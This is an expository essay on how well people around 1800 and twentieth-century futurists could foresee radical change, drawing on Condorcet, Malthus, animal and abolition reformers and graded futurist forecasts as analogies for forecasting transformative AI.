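# Forecasting a radically changed future from historical eras: the "1800 with a crystal ball" problem

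## The thought experiment and the terms it needs

The crystal-ball problem is the difficulty of understanding or using a true but partial glimpse of a distant, much changed period. In the thought experiment behind it, an observer in 1800 gets an accurate view of only part of the world in 2000, such as a city street, a page of trade statistics, or one person's working day. The question is what the observer learns from it.

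The question matters now because many researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change the world at least as much as industrialization did. Some of them publish detailed accounts of how this will happen, but nobody can check most of those accounts yet. People in 1800 faced a change of comparable size, and historians now know how it turned out, so their case gives some indication of how much anyone can foresee before such a change.

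A real forecaster has to find out what will happen and then make sense of it, while an observer with a crystal ball only has to make sense of it. If an intelligent person fails even at that, ordinary forecasting must be harder still. But people today have better tools. *animal welfare in 1800*, a 2026 post about the prospects of an imaginary British animal reformer, points out that Britain had not yet held its first census and that hardly anyone was trying to picture a radically different future. A failure in 1800 is therefore good evidence that the task is hard, but weaker evidence about how a modern forecaster will do at it.

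### Describing, explaining and acting

To "learn from the glimpse" can mean to describe the later world, to explain how it came about, or to know what to do in 1800 given that it is coming. People arguing about foresight easily shift from one meaning to another, because someone who has described a thing correctly tends to feel that they will also be able to explain it and know how to respond.

The example of horses shows that someone can describe and explain the future correctly and still give bad advice. Suppose the crystal ball shows the farms and roads of 2000 with scarcely a working horse on them. The observer can describe this at once, and may correctly guess that machines took over the work. But advising a breeder to leave the horse trade in 1800 would have been about a century too early. According to *animal welfare in 1800*, steam power greatly increased the demand for horses in coal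 mines and transport, and their numbers did not begin to fall until the 1910s. The date is best taken as approximate, because the post opens with a disclaimer that its author is not a historian and a request for fact-checking.

A true description can also be hard to believe without an explanation. In a conversation in late 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, discussed an example. Ngo guessed that a Yudkowsky of the 1930s, told what would actually happen with nuclear weapons over the next eighty years, would have called the story "insanely optimistic". He would have extrapolated from the trend of technology that, thirty years after the first bomb, people would be able to build one in the back yard, and that governments would be too incompetent to stop them. Ngo conceded that he could not have found a compelling reply at the time. The reply depended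 on facts about uranium. Yudkowsky noted that not every country can mine it, and that the centrifuges that enrich it remained hard to build outside the most developed countries. Ngo concluded that plans for arms control become far better once the planners know how enrichment works.

Yudkowsky did not accept the moral as a general rule. He argued that learning that something is more complicated than it first looked does not mean that governments have more ways to control it. Countries learned about biological weapons and signed treaties, for example, but Carl Shulman added in the same conversation that the great powers cared too little to include any means of verification. The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons did include verification, and by his account it worked. Explanation therefore seems close to necessary for useful action on this scale, but it is plainly not sufficient.

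Knowing that a project will fail also doesn't tell people how to succeed. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, a later conversation in the same series, Yudkowsky recalled the Dartmouth project of the 1950s, whose organisers hoped to make great progress towards machine intelligence in one summer. They learned from failing that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to solve it. If a crystal ball had shown them the failure in advance, it would have saved them a summer, but they still would not have known what to do instead.

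### A pump for coal mines

The steam engine example reverses the crystal ball experiment, because the observer clearly sees an object in the present and has to work forward from it. *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be* quotes a passage from The Atlantic in which Derek Thompson asks the reader to imagine seeing an early English steam engine in 1780. One might accurately call it a device for pumping water out of coal mines, but anyone who stopped there would have learned almost nothing about what followed: the Industrial Revolution, widespread prosperity, globalisation, a changing climate, and the capacity for a world war.

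Thompson proposes a better description, "a lever for detaching economic growth from population growth". The idea is that for most of history an economy grew mainly by adding people, who ate most of the extra output, while engines allowed output to grow much faster than the number of workers. He thinks such a description would have let an eighteenth-century writer predict the future.

This claim is too strong. From the lever one can derive rising output per head and, with some effort, a few of its effects. One cannot derive world wars or changes in the climate without adding many facts about politics and chemistry that nobody had in 1780. The writer would also have needed a way to pick this description over its rivals. Thompson knows which device to choose because he knows what happened next. Eighteenth-century England was full of ingenious new devices, and a writer who hailed each one as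 the lever that would free growth from population would have been right about very few.

The example does support a narrower conclusion. An accurate answer to "what is this?" can leave out the one property that will matter, because which property matters depends on what other people later build around the thing. The answer can also go out of date in ways that an attentive observer would notice. *animal welfare in 1800* mentions that by 1800 steam engines were driving textile factories and grinding grain. Someone who had described the steam engine as a "pump" in 1780 and looked again twenty years later would have had to revise that answer, and might have begun to wonder what else a general source of motion could do.

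### Two lessons from the same century

People draw opposite lessons from such stories, one of which is humility about detailed forecasts. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Stranger Than History*, relays a summary of a 2007 essay in which readers imagine explaining quantum physics or the internet to people from 1900. According to the summary, modern civilisation would be unrecognisable to them, which raises the question of what the world will look like a hundred years from now, and the expected answer is that nobody can say.

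The other moral is that the future will not resemble the present, whatever common sense suggests. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses the steam engine to argue against what it calls a bias toward the status quo. It charts five measures: life expectancy, income per head, the share of people outside extreme poverty, the energy that societies capture, and the share of people living in a democracy. All five are largely flat from 1000 BC until about 1800, then rise sharply. A person in 1800 who expected more of the same had nearly three thousand years of evidence and was wrong. *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* goes further and allows only two plausible futures. Either AI progress slows down, or superintelligent AI brings digital minds, Dyson spheres (structures that would capture the energy of a whole star) and things stranger than anyone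 has thought of. On this view, it is implausible that AI will transform the world while factory farming goes on as before.

The two morals are compatible. One can be confident that a period will be very different without knowing how, much as one can be sure that a shuffled pack is out of order without knowing the top card. Either side goes wrong when it claims more than its moral supports. Ignorance of the future is no evidence that little will change, and that forecast needs its own evidence like any other. Nor is the surprise that awaited the people of 1800 evidence for Dyson spheres in particular. If anything, it counts against any list of future marvels, since an observer in 1800 would have got such a list wrong.

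How much the modern world would surprise someone from the past is open to dispute. Marginal Revolution's *Within one hundred years the future is going to get very weird* (2021) expects radical change from AI, genetic engineering and several other sources, but concedes that, although people are much richer and more secure than in 1921, "a lot of basic structures of the world remain broadly the same". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that somebody from 1900 would find the modern world unrecognisable. The disagreement is largely about which parts of the world one chooses to look at. The internet would baffle a visitor from 1900, but nation states, wages, newspapers, marriage and the stock exchange would be familiar. An observer whose crystal ball showed a wedding would therefore form a very different idea of the coming century from one whose crystal ball showed a data centre.

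The thought experiment in *animal welfare in 1800* is meant to give readers a gut sense of how counterintuitive the future is likely to be. The paper warns against inferring that because people then could not predict one thing, people now cannot predict another. It adds that the AI transition looks much faster than the industrial one, so people alive today will see a good deal of it and be able to respond. That seems consoling, though a faster change also leaves less time to respond. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) addresses a more specific fault in how people reason about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do). They usually imagine it arriving in a world basically like the present one, although almost everyone agrees that the world will have changed by then. Kokotajlo suggests either reasoning so abstractly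 that the argument holds whatever happens in between, or listing particular changes that might come first and testing the argument against each.

### Analogies, base rates, forecasts and scenarios

A *historical analogy* is an inference that a new case will resemble a past one because the two share some features. The inference can fail because the outcome may depend on features they don't share. Human abilities took off very fast by the standards of biology, and Ngo once found it fairly compelling that AI would do the same. After looking into the details, he came to think that a sharp shift in culture had caused part of the human take-off, and that nothing like it would occur in AI training. Yudkowsky replied that AI has accelerants that humans lacked, such as the possibility of running more of it. Comparing features in this way could not settle the matter without an account of which ones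 made the human take-off fast.

People who reject one analogy tend to use another. *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be* argues that earlier labour-saving inventions are no guide to a technology that could do every job, because a rocket that reaches 99% of orbital velocity falls back to Earth while a slightly stronger one opens up the solar system. The analogy illustrates a threshold very well, but we would have to study work itself to find out whether its automation has one.

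A forecaster can use many precedents instead of one. A *reference class* is the set of past cases chosen for comparison, and a *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in that set. The chart of five measures allows a rough example. Under a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if an event has happened in *s* out of *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Let each century be a trial, and let the event be a steep rise in living standards. An observer in 1800 who looks back to 1000 BC counts 28 centuries without one, and the rule gives 1/30, or about 3%. An observer in 2000 counts 2 in 30, which gives 3/32, or about 9%. If the observer in 2000 instead counts only the centuries since the start of industry as comparable, the count is 2 out of 2, and the chance is 3/4. Changing the reference class alone has moved the answer from 9%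 to 75%. Laplace's rule also treats the centuries as interchangeable, an assumption that someone who expects a break with the past would reject.

A *forecast* is a claim about the future, ideally with a probability and a way to check it. "Living standards in Britain will double by 1900" is a forecast, and it would be a better one if its author added a probability, such as 20%, and said how to measure living standards. A *scenario* is a dated, concrete story of how events might unfold, and it need not be the most likely outcome. AI 2027 is a scenario about the coming years of AI development. Its writers worked through one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the result and started again. Afterwards they wrote a second, more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises. The two endings cannot both come true, so the document as a whole cannot be a forecast in the strict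 sense, though a reader can extract forecasts from it.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely. A claim that several things all happen is a *conjunction*, and it can't be more likely than any of its parts. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has about a 35% chance (0.9^10). So a critic who shows that a scenario is improbable has shown very little, because every scenario with enough detail is improbable. An improbable scenario may still help someone test whether a general view of the future makes sense when spelled out.

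### Why the past looks easier than it was

Anyone who judges the forecasts of an observer in 1800 already knows what happened next. In 1970 the American historian David Hackett Fischer named one resulting error the *historian's fallacy*, the assumption that people in the past saw events from the same point of view, and with the same information, as those who study them later. His example was the argument that the United States should have foreseen the attack on Pearl Harbor because there were so many signs of it. There were many signs, but later readers forget the countless others that pointed elsewhere. *Hindsight bias* is the related tendency to judge a known outcome as having been more predictable than it was. Someone can avoid the fallacy by listing only what people knew at the time, and still show the bias by exaggerating how clearly that knowledge pointed to what happened.

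Both errors make the observer seem better at forecasting than he would have been. A modern reader who imagines England in 1780 thinks immediately of the steam engine. An educated person of that decade was also hearing about the American Revolution and, from 1783, manned balloon flights, and could reasonably have guessed that the balloon would matter more.

Yudkowsky suggested a test for this in his conversation with Ngo, when they disagreed about whether neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, had improved smoothly or in jumps. He was not much impressed by a graph drawn afterwards that makes progress look continuous, unless someone at the time was using the same graph to make correct predictions. He also advised separately asking two people who had been there, rather than anyone who had learned "an ordered history" of only the parts of the past that fit a theory of how the present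 came about.

Military historians use a similar rule, which they sometimes call the fog of war technique, when they judge a commander's decisions by what he knew at the time. The crystal ball deliberately relaxes this rule by giving the observer one piece of later knowledge, while everything else in the observer's head stays as it was in 1800. If the ball shows a woman sitting for eight hours in front of a lighted pane of glass and moving her fingers, a modern reader immediately sees office work and has to make an effort to see what the observer would, perhaps an invalid or some kind of devotion. No witnesses from 1800 are left to correct such guesses, but several writers of the 1790s, including Thomas Malthus and the Marquis de Condorcet, wrote down what they expected of the future.

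## What forecasters and reformers could see around 1800

The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and an official of the French Academy of Sciences, wrote his forecast while hiding from the Revolution he had supported. The authorities arrested him soon after he finished it, and he died in 1794. He killed himself, according to the introduction to *The Future Progress of the Human Mind*, an extract on a Fordham University website. His book, *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, came out in 1795. Keith Michael Baker points out in a note to his 2004 translation that it still has no definitive edition. The printed text contains additions that Condorcet presumably made himself.

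The last of its ten chapters, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man* in the English version of 1796, deals with the future. Condorcet begins by observing that people can predict nature almost with certainty where they know its laws, and with considerable probability where they have only experience to go on. He sees no reason why they should not do the same for human history, provided they claim no more certainty than their observations allow. He hopes that inequality between nations will disappear, that inequality within each nation will shrink, and that human beings will improve. Some of the specific predictions that follow have proved much more accurate than others.

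| What Condorcet expected | What had happened by 2000 |
|---|---|
| The whole New World shortly becomes independent | Most of the mainland was independent by the 1820s, many Caribbean islands only after 1960 |
| The Dutch soon lose their monopoly of spices | The Dutch East India Company collapsed in 1799 |
| Sugar grown in Africa puts an end to the slave trade | The trade ended, but for other reasons |
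| Europeans come to respect the independence of Africa and Asia | European empires grew for another century and broke up mostly after 1945 |
| Common funds support the old, widows and orphans | State pensions and social insurance spread from the 1880s |
| Women gain the same rights as men | Largely true in law, with many exceptions |
| Less land and labour feed more people | True |
| Medicine ends contagious disease, and life lengthens without any known limit | Life expectancy more than doubled and smallpox disappeared, but other infections remained |
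| Nations come to regard war as a crime | Two world wars, then a United Nations charter that forbids aggression |
| Tyrants and priests survive only in history and on the stage | False |
| A universal language of signs makes error in science almost impossible | False |
| Parents pass on to their children the improvements they have made in themselves | Genetics gives this little support |

Few of Condorcet's predictions carry a date, and those dates are no more exact than "soon" or "shortly". A reader can therefore never say that a prediction has failed, because it may still come true. Someone who checked the list in 1900 would have found larger empires than in 1794, almost no country where women could vote in national elections, and very few with state pensions. The list looks much better a century later.

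Condorcet's correct forecasts usually came from taking something that already worked on a small scale and asking what would happen if everyone had it. Pensions are the clearest case. He observed that a labourer's family, unlike a landowner's, depended on one man's health, and he called this a necessary cause of poverty. Mathematicians had already learned to calculate annuities from the chances of death at each age. A common fund could therefore support those who lived to be old out of the savings of those who died early, and Condorcet saw that either the state or private associations could run one. He reasoned about science in the same way. He estimated that scarcely one in fifty talented people got the instruction they needed, so general schooling would greatly increase the number of scientists. Better notation and teaching would also let each generation start further ahead, and he remarked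 that a young man leaving school might already know more mathematics than Newton had.

Condorcet did much worse with politics, because he thought that knowledge would bring virtue. He wrote that nature has connected truth, happiness and virtue "by a chain which cannot be broken", so he expected people who understood the world better to stop conquering each other. He wrote this while a government that professed many of his principles was hunting him. In his closing lines, he admitted that the prospect of a better future consoled him for the crimes around him. That doesn't make his forecast wrong, but it gave him a reason to accept it too easily.

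Condorcet correctly predicted that the slave trade would end, but he was wrong about the cause. A reformer who acted on his prediction would have put money into African sugar plantations, whereas the campaign that ended the British trade went through Parliament.

### Malthus's arithmetic

Condorcet anticipated the objection that if people lived longer and more comfortably, their numbers would grow and might one day outrun their food. He replied that this day was very remote, and that nobody could tell what science would be able to turn into food by that time. He added that people would by then have fewer children, because they would see their duty as giving them happiness rather than merely existence.

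Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, thought that population was already pressing on the food supply and always had been. He published his essay in 1798, partly in reply to Condorcet and the English radical William Godwin, and revised it for almost thirty years. The argument of the sixth edition, *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1826), starts with the northern states of America, where food was plentiful, people married young, and the population had kept doubling in less than twenty-five years for a century and a half. The back settlements had doubled in fifteen years, and the seventeenth-century economist William Petty had thought ten years possible, but Malthus used the slowest rate so that nobody could accuse him of exaggerating.

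Malthus had no such record for food. He allowed that Britain, with the best possible policy, might double its produce in the first twenty-five years, but he thought it could not do so again in the next twenty-five because farmers would by then be working poorer soil. He therefore assumed that each later period would add the same amount as the first, which he called more generous than experience of the land would justify.

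If both quantities start at 1, then after *n* periods of twenty-five years the population would be 2^*n* and the food *n* + 1. Malthus gave Britain a starting population of 11 million. After a century, or four periods, there would be 176 million people and food for 55 million, leaving 121 million without food. For the whole earth, he calculated that the ratio of population to food would be 256 to 9 after two centuries, or eight periods, and 4,096 to 13 after three centuries. The first edition had started Britain at 7 million, because the country had not yet held a census, and gave the ratio as 512 to 10 after two and a quarter centuries, or nine periods.

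Malthus's ratio, which leads to 256 billion people, shows what would happen if nothing held population back, and he argued that something always must. He divided the checks into those that prevent births, such as late marriage, and those that shorten lives, such as hunger, disease and war. In his account, when food becomes more plentiful, labourers marry earlier and have more children. The extra workers push wages down and the price of food up, and the poor end up about where they began. He therefore forecast that nothing could bring about "any great permanent melioration" in the condition of the lower classes.

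### What he got wrong

The world's population grew from about one billion in 1800 to about 6.1 billion in 2000. It doubled about 2.6 times, or once every 77 years, whereas Malthus's unchecked rate would have produced eight doublings. Food supply grew somewhat faster than population. By rough estimates, people in 2000 ate perhaps seven or eight times as many calories in total as people in 1800, and farmers also grew much more animal feed.

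This is close to the ninefold increase in food over two centuries that Malthus's rule allows. The rule fails for the later decades, since the world fed about 3.6 billion more people in 2000 than in 1950, and the rule allows for only two billion more in fifty years. But over the whole period, his guess about food was less wrong than his account of population, even though he had the least evidence about food and a century and a half of records on population.

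The United States, the source of those records, shows where Malthus's forecast went wrong. Its population, helped by immigration, kept doubling about every twenty-five years until the 1860s, then grew more slowly. Growth slowed because American women were having fewer children, about seven each in 1800 and fewer than four in 1900. Hunger was not the reason, since the country was exporting grain. Over the next century, birth rates fell in most of the world too, and rising output went into higher living standards instead of supporting more people. Malthus had described the long past fairly well, but his description soon stopped applying.

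Probably no one in 1800 could have foreseen synthetic fertiliser, one of the causes of the changes that followed. Chemists knew that air is mostly nitrogen, and in 1785 Claude Louis Berthollet had shown that ammonia consists of nitrogen and hydrogen. But they did not yet know that crops often run short of nitrogen in a form they can use, which agricultural chemists established only in the following decades, so they could not see how ammonia was connected with food. Fritz Haber made ammonia from its elements in 1909, a German factory began large-scale production in 1913, and by common estimates around two-fifths of the people alive in 2000 depended on it for their food. Haber also directed Germany's first large poison gas attack, in 1915, which is hard to reconcile with Condorcet's claim that an unbreakable chain links truth, happiness and virtue.

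Condorcet allowed for an invention of this kind when he wrote of "converting the elements of life into substances" that people could use, though he had no idea how it would work. His general trust in progress led him to the right answer about food, but it also led him to predict a universal language, so a reader in 1800 could not have relied on it to tell which prediction was right.

Other sources of food were easier to see. Breeders had roughly doubled the weight of British cattle and sheep over the previous century, and an observer could have expected further gains. Malthus considered the thinly populated parts of the world, but he thought new land could bring only brief relief and questioned whether settlers had any right to drive its inhabitants into a corner to starve. He nevertheless expected the United States to do this to the Indians until none were left. Condorcet also thought some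 of the peoples he called savage would disappear. Both men foresaw the settlers' advance but were too sure that its victims would not survive.

Of the changes to come, someone in 1800 had the best chance of inferring the fall in birth rates. Historians now find that French couples were already having fewer children by the late eighteenth century, although hardly anybody could have shown it at the time. But Malthus described a motive for having fewer children in his own book. He wrote of a man who hesitates to marry because a family might lower his rank, force him to give up his habits, and leave him unable to educate his children as well as his parents educated him. Such a man has more to lose as he grows richer. If enough labourers came to think as he did, prosperity would reduce births instead of increasing them. Malthus saw this motive clearly among people with a position to keep up, and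 knew that it already restrained many others, but he did not expect it to grow strong enough to break the link between prosperity and population growth. Contraception would have made the inference easier still, but he seems to have counted it among the vices.

### One number from 2000

Suppose the crystal ball shows each man a single figure, a world population of about six billion in 2000, and nothing else.

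Malthus would not be much surprised by a population of six billion, since his most generous assumption about food production allowed for nine billion. He would conclude that farming had improved more than he thought likely, then ask what had kept the population so far below the 256 billion that unchecked growth would have produced. In 1800 he would have blamed vice and misery, because he did not add a third check, moral restraint, until the 1803 edition. He would probably picture a planet covered in labourers living on the edge of hunger, and advise his contemporaries not to expect too much from reform.

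If Condorcet had lived to see the figure of six billion, he would have taken the sixfold growth in population as proof that the practical arts had advanced as he predicted. He had argued that science, schooling, equality and peace advance together, so he would have inferred that the rest of his programme had succeeded too. He would have had no reason to suspect the wars of the twentieth century, which killed tens of millions of people but left no obvious mark on the total.

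The figure of six billion people would have made both men more confident without settling their dispute, because it is consistent with both theories, which differ over how those people live. Average life expectancy would have been far more useful. It was around thirty years in 1800 and over sixty-five in 2000, and Malthus could hardly have explained so many long lives by misery. The number of children per woman would also have helped, by showing him that births had fallen while food was becoming more plentiful. To know which fact to ask a crystal ball for, an observer needs rival theories that make different predictions about it.

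### What to do in 1750

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, doubted that it would have helped much if an observer also had the right theory and knew that industry was about to transform the world. He made the argument in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which he later discussed with readers in *AMA or discuss my 80k podcast episode*. His example was someone in 1750 who knows that industrialisation will matter enormously and wants to make the world of 2000 better. Garfinkel could not see what that person should do to change things "in a foreseeably positive way". Readers have sometimes moved his example back to the 1500s, which makes the claim much easier to accept, because by 1750 steam engines had been pumping water out of British mines for decades.

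In this argument, how much is at stake is a separate question from how much anyone can do about it. His 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, raises the same concern. It accepts that AI may matter as much as farming or industry did, but asks whether that should influence what people do today. Trying to steer such a large change is worthwhile only if somebody can steer it and can tell which direction is better, but many people who work on the risks of AI reason that it must be worthwhile because the change is so large.

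Most of what a well-meaning person could have done about industry supports Garfinkel's argument. Such a person might have helped children by campaigning for laws against child labour in the mills. But if that campaign had failed, others would very likely have won similar laws in the next generation, and by 2000 it would make little difference who had won them first. Someone might instead have tried to hasten or delay the steam engine, but even now historians would have trouble saying which would have left the world of 2000 better off.

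Garfinkel allowed for some exceptions. A great economic change may make politics unstable, and people might reduce the danger of war or collapse. It may also bring *lock-in*, when a choice becomes very hard to reverse. For example, the United States Constitution of 1787 gives every state two senators, whatever its population, and forbids any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The rule was still in force in 2000, and the delegates could foresee that it would favour small states for as long as it lasted. It was less clear whether the rule would make the year 2000 better, and Americans still disagree about that.

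### An animal reformer in 1800

The 2026 post about an imaginary British animal reformer, which the previous section used for its example of horses, tries the same question on a narrower problem. The reformer lives in a world of nearly a billion people and about as many livestock, almost all of them on small farms. The animals have little shelter and no veterinary care, and butchers slaughter them crudely and in public. Factory farms lie almost 150 years ahead. (The date depends on what one counts, since farmers in Delaware were raising large flocks of chickens indoors in the 1920s.)

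Most of the evidence a reformer could observe in 1800 would have been misleading. Meat consumption per person in Britain seems to have peaked around 1750 and was probably falling in 1800, as labourers moved to towns and lived on cheap bread. Roughly half the country's livestock were sheep, which farmers kept mainly for wool, and cotton was quickly replacing wool in clothing. A careful forecaster might well have concluded that Britain would keep fewer animals in future.

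The forecaster also could not have inferred factory farms from any machine then in use, because they depended on discoveries in biology. Chickens that never see sunlight develop weak bones unless their feed contains vitamin D, so farmers could not keep large flocks indoors all year until they knew about vitamins. Animals packed closely together also infect one another, and antibiotics made the crowding much cheaper to sustain. Nobody in 1800 had imagined vitamins or antibiotics. The post makes the same point about laboratory animals, since Britain had no drug industry and hardly anyone had heard of experiments on live animals. But a reformer could look at the cleared forests, the growth of whaling and the small fleet of sail-powered trawlers at Brixham in Devon, and guess that a growing population would empty the seas.

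Contrary to the post, some people around 1800 were seriously trying to imagine a radically different future. Condorcet had done so, and in 1771 the French writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier had published a popular novel set in the year 2440. But Condorcet would have been little help to the reformer, because his chapter on the future is about humans and mentions domestic animals only as evidence that parents can pass on improved qualities to their offspring.

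In 1800, the obvious cause for a reformer concerned about animals was blood sports such as cockfighting, a common weekly entertainment. By the post's rough estimate, cockfighting accounted for at most about 1% of the animals people killed. If the crystal ball showed the reformer a shed of twenty thousand chickens in 2000, they would learn that farms matter far more, but would still have no law to propose against a building that nobody could construct for another century. The most promising plan would be to establish a general principle, such as that the suffering of farm animals matters for its own sake, and hope that it would still influence people when the sheds were built.

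### Reforms that lasted

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, had already stated that principle in a footnote to a book of 1789. He argued that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, and that their inability to reason or talk does not excuse cruelty to them. Campaigners still quote the passage, partly because it does not depend on any forecast. It applies to a hen in a modern poultry shed, which Bentham never saw, as well as to a carthorse.

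Bentham's footnote has not led to protection for most of the animals it covers. He saw nothing wrong with eating animals as long as people killed them without tormenting them, and far more animals lived in poor conditions in 2000 than in his lifetime. Parliament did outlaw cruelty to cattle, horses and sheep in 1822, and it banned cockfighting in 1835. But the campaign against blood sports drew much of its support from people who worried about working-class morals, and it succeeded without much agreement that animals mattered for themselves. So the most lasting practical success of the period came from an argument about human morals, which was of very little use to later reformers who opposed factory farming.

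The abolition of the slave trade is harder for a pessimist to explain. Members of Parliament introduced bills to end it in the 1790s, but most failed. The abolitionists kept campaigning through petitions, local committees and a boycott of slave-grown sugar, and in 1807 Parliament banned the trade. The British navy then spent heavily on stopping other nations' slave ships as well. Some of the abolitionists also helped found the first animal welfare society in 1824. The abolitionists knew that ending the slave trade would be an improvement, and two centuries later almost everyone agrees with them.

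Garfinkel could answer that the abolitionists were not trying to steer industrialisation. They were attacking an existing evil, and the effort would have been justified even if none of its effects had lasted until 2000. Historians also disagree about how long the slave trade would have survived without the campaign. With that answer, Garfinkel would save his narrow claim but concede that people in 1800 could do lasting good without foreseeing the world of 2000, as long as they chose a wrong that would still be wrong in any future they could imagine.

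Foresight might have helped abolitionists. British cotton mills created an enormous demand for cotton, and planters in the American South met it with slave labour. The number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 900,000 in 1800 to nearly four million in 1860. An abolitionist in the 1780s who foresaw the growth of the mills would have had a strong reason to press for an early end to slavery in America, before it became so profitable. It is doubtful that anyone could have won that fight, since the southern states had great influence over the new Constitution.

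### New machines, old politics

In 1800 about 2 or 3% of the British population could vote, and the voting rules had hardly changed for four centuries. Parliament began to extend the vote in 1832, and by 2000 almost every adult citizen had it. A plan for the distant future that assumed Parliament would stay as it was in 1800 would have been badly wrong, even if it predicted the effects of steam power well.

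The 2026 post cited earlier on Dyson spheres, which considers only two futures plausible, argues that animal advocates make this mistake about AI. Some of them expect artificial general intelligence to solve the technical problems of growing meat from cells, but still expect farming lobbies to get the product banned. According to the post, there is no obvious mechanism by which the politics of 2026 would still matter in such a world. An AI that could do the scientists' work could also do the work of the campaigners, lobbyists and officials. These advocates are making an *incongruent forecast*, one that changes one part of the world but leaves alone other parts that the same change would alter.

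The post illustrates the pace of change with an example from Daniel Kokotajlo, in which someone lives in England from 1520 to 2020 but experiences time a hundred times more slowly than everyone else, so that five centuries feel like five years. In the first year, the state religion changes several times within months, yet people still read by candlelight and travel by horse. In the fourth year, railways arrive in January and the First World War begins in December. Someone who made plans that January based on the institutions of the time would have had to abandon most of those plans by summer.

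The illustration also counts against the strongest version of the claim. Britain in 2000 still had a monarch, two Houses of Parliament, an established church and property law that a landowner of 1800 would have recognised, and some of the same families still owned large estates. Old institutions can survive a complete change in technology if the people who run them adapt. The post's answer would be that industry left human beings in charge of Parliament and the courts, while AI may replace human judgement. If so, neither Parliament's survival nor its reform in 1832 is much of a guide to what comes next.

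One reader objected that even if the future will be very strange, advocates should spend their money in much the same way, because research on that future may not produce advice anyone can act on. The post's author partly agreed. Someone who thinks advanced AI is far off, or too unpredictable to plan for, has good reason to continue ordinary campaigns, and someone who thinks it is near can try to influence the AI itself. The author objects to plans that assume a revolution in technology will leave the same regulators in place.

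The experience of reformers around 1800 suggests sorting such plans by whether they depend on predicting how politics will change. The campaigners who won the Acts of 1807 and 1822 got them through the unreformed Parliament. They didn't need to guess what would replace it, because they chose reforms they could finish before it changed. Similarly, a campaign for a welfare law that could pass in two years doesn't depend on predicting what AI will do to legislatures. A plan to lobby for cultivated meat after machines outperform every lobbyist does, and its supporters would have to explain why anyone would still listen to human lobbyists.

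## How the long-range forecasts of twentieth-century futurists turned out

Condorcet dated hardly any of his predictions. Twentieth-century futurists published far more and sometimes named a year, so later readers could count how often they were right. Two people who did so in 2022 reached nearly opposite conclusions.

The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, leaving aside those who are famous for having been right. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he answered Cowen's question with a study he had commissioned from a consultancy, Arb Research. The study assessed forecasts by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-century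 science fiction. Karnofsky chose them by remembering that phrase and looking up whom it meant. They were famous for their stories, but Arb graded only their non-fiction.

### Grading the Big Three

Arb collected 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the non-fiction the three men wrote. Its staff extracted predictions by pattern-matching and by hand, and dropped those unrelated to technology. Contractors then helped grade each one as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The work took about eight weeks, and Arb offered to pay readers for every error they found.

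The table covers predictions made at least thirty years ahead. Karnofsky leaves out the ambiguous ones when he calculates the share each man got right, and the last column counts them as failures.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right (ambiguous left out) | Share right (ambiguous as failures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
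| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Graders therefore could not settle 69 of the 458 predictions, or 15%. That figure understates how vague the predictions were, because one with an invented date could still count as right. Only 25 were difficult, concerned purely with what technology could do, and dated by their author. Ten of those were Asimov's. Five were right, one was wrong and four were ambiguous, so his score is 83% if the ambiguous ones are excluded and 50% if they count as misses.

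Some of the forecasts were strikingly accurate. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in preparation, and that people would study documents and read passages from books on their telephone screens. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1964 that people could reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, and might run a business from Bali as easily as from London. Heinlein did worst. Several of his correct predictions were that something probably impossible, such as time travel, would not happen. He also wrote in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would conquer it.

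Karnofsky concluded that Asimov looked impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein unserious, and that the overall record was "fine". He had an interest in that conclusion because a poor record would have weakened his own claims about AI, but he published the full lists so that others could disagree.

Arb also rated each prediction for difficulty on a scale of one to five. A one meant the thing was already generally known, a three that it was speculative but on trend, and a five that it was "prescient, no trend to go off". Heinlein did much worse on the difficult predictions, those rated four or five, getting one right out of the 17 that graders could settle. But Asimov's share of correct predictions rose slightly, from 44% to 48%, and Clarke's rose from 47% to 58%. The samples are small, so these increases may be due to chance. They may also be due to hindsight bias, since the graders knew which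 predictions had come true.

### Luu's grades

Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, linked to a much harsher assessment that September. Dan Luu, who writes about software and computer hardware, argued that futurists had a bad record overall, and that this counted against present attempts to predict the distant future. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and excluded those who had made no predictions he could use.

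Several of the others were too vague to grade or had mostly written about dates still to come. Of those Luu could score, the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right (7%), and the business writer Patrick Dixon got 8 of 79 (10%). The physicist Michio Kaku got about 3% right in the half of his 1997 book that Luu read.

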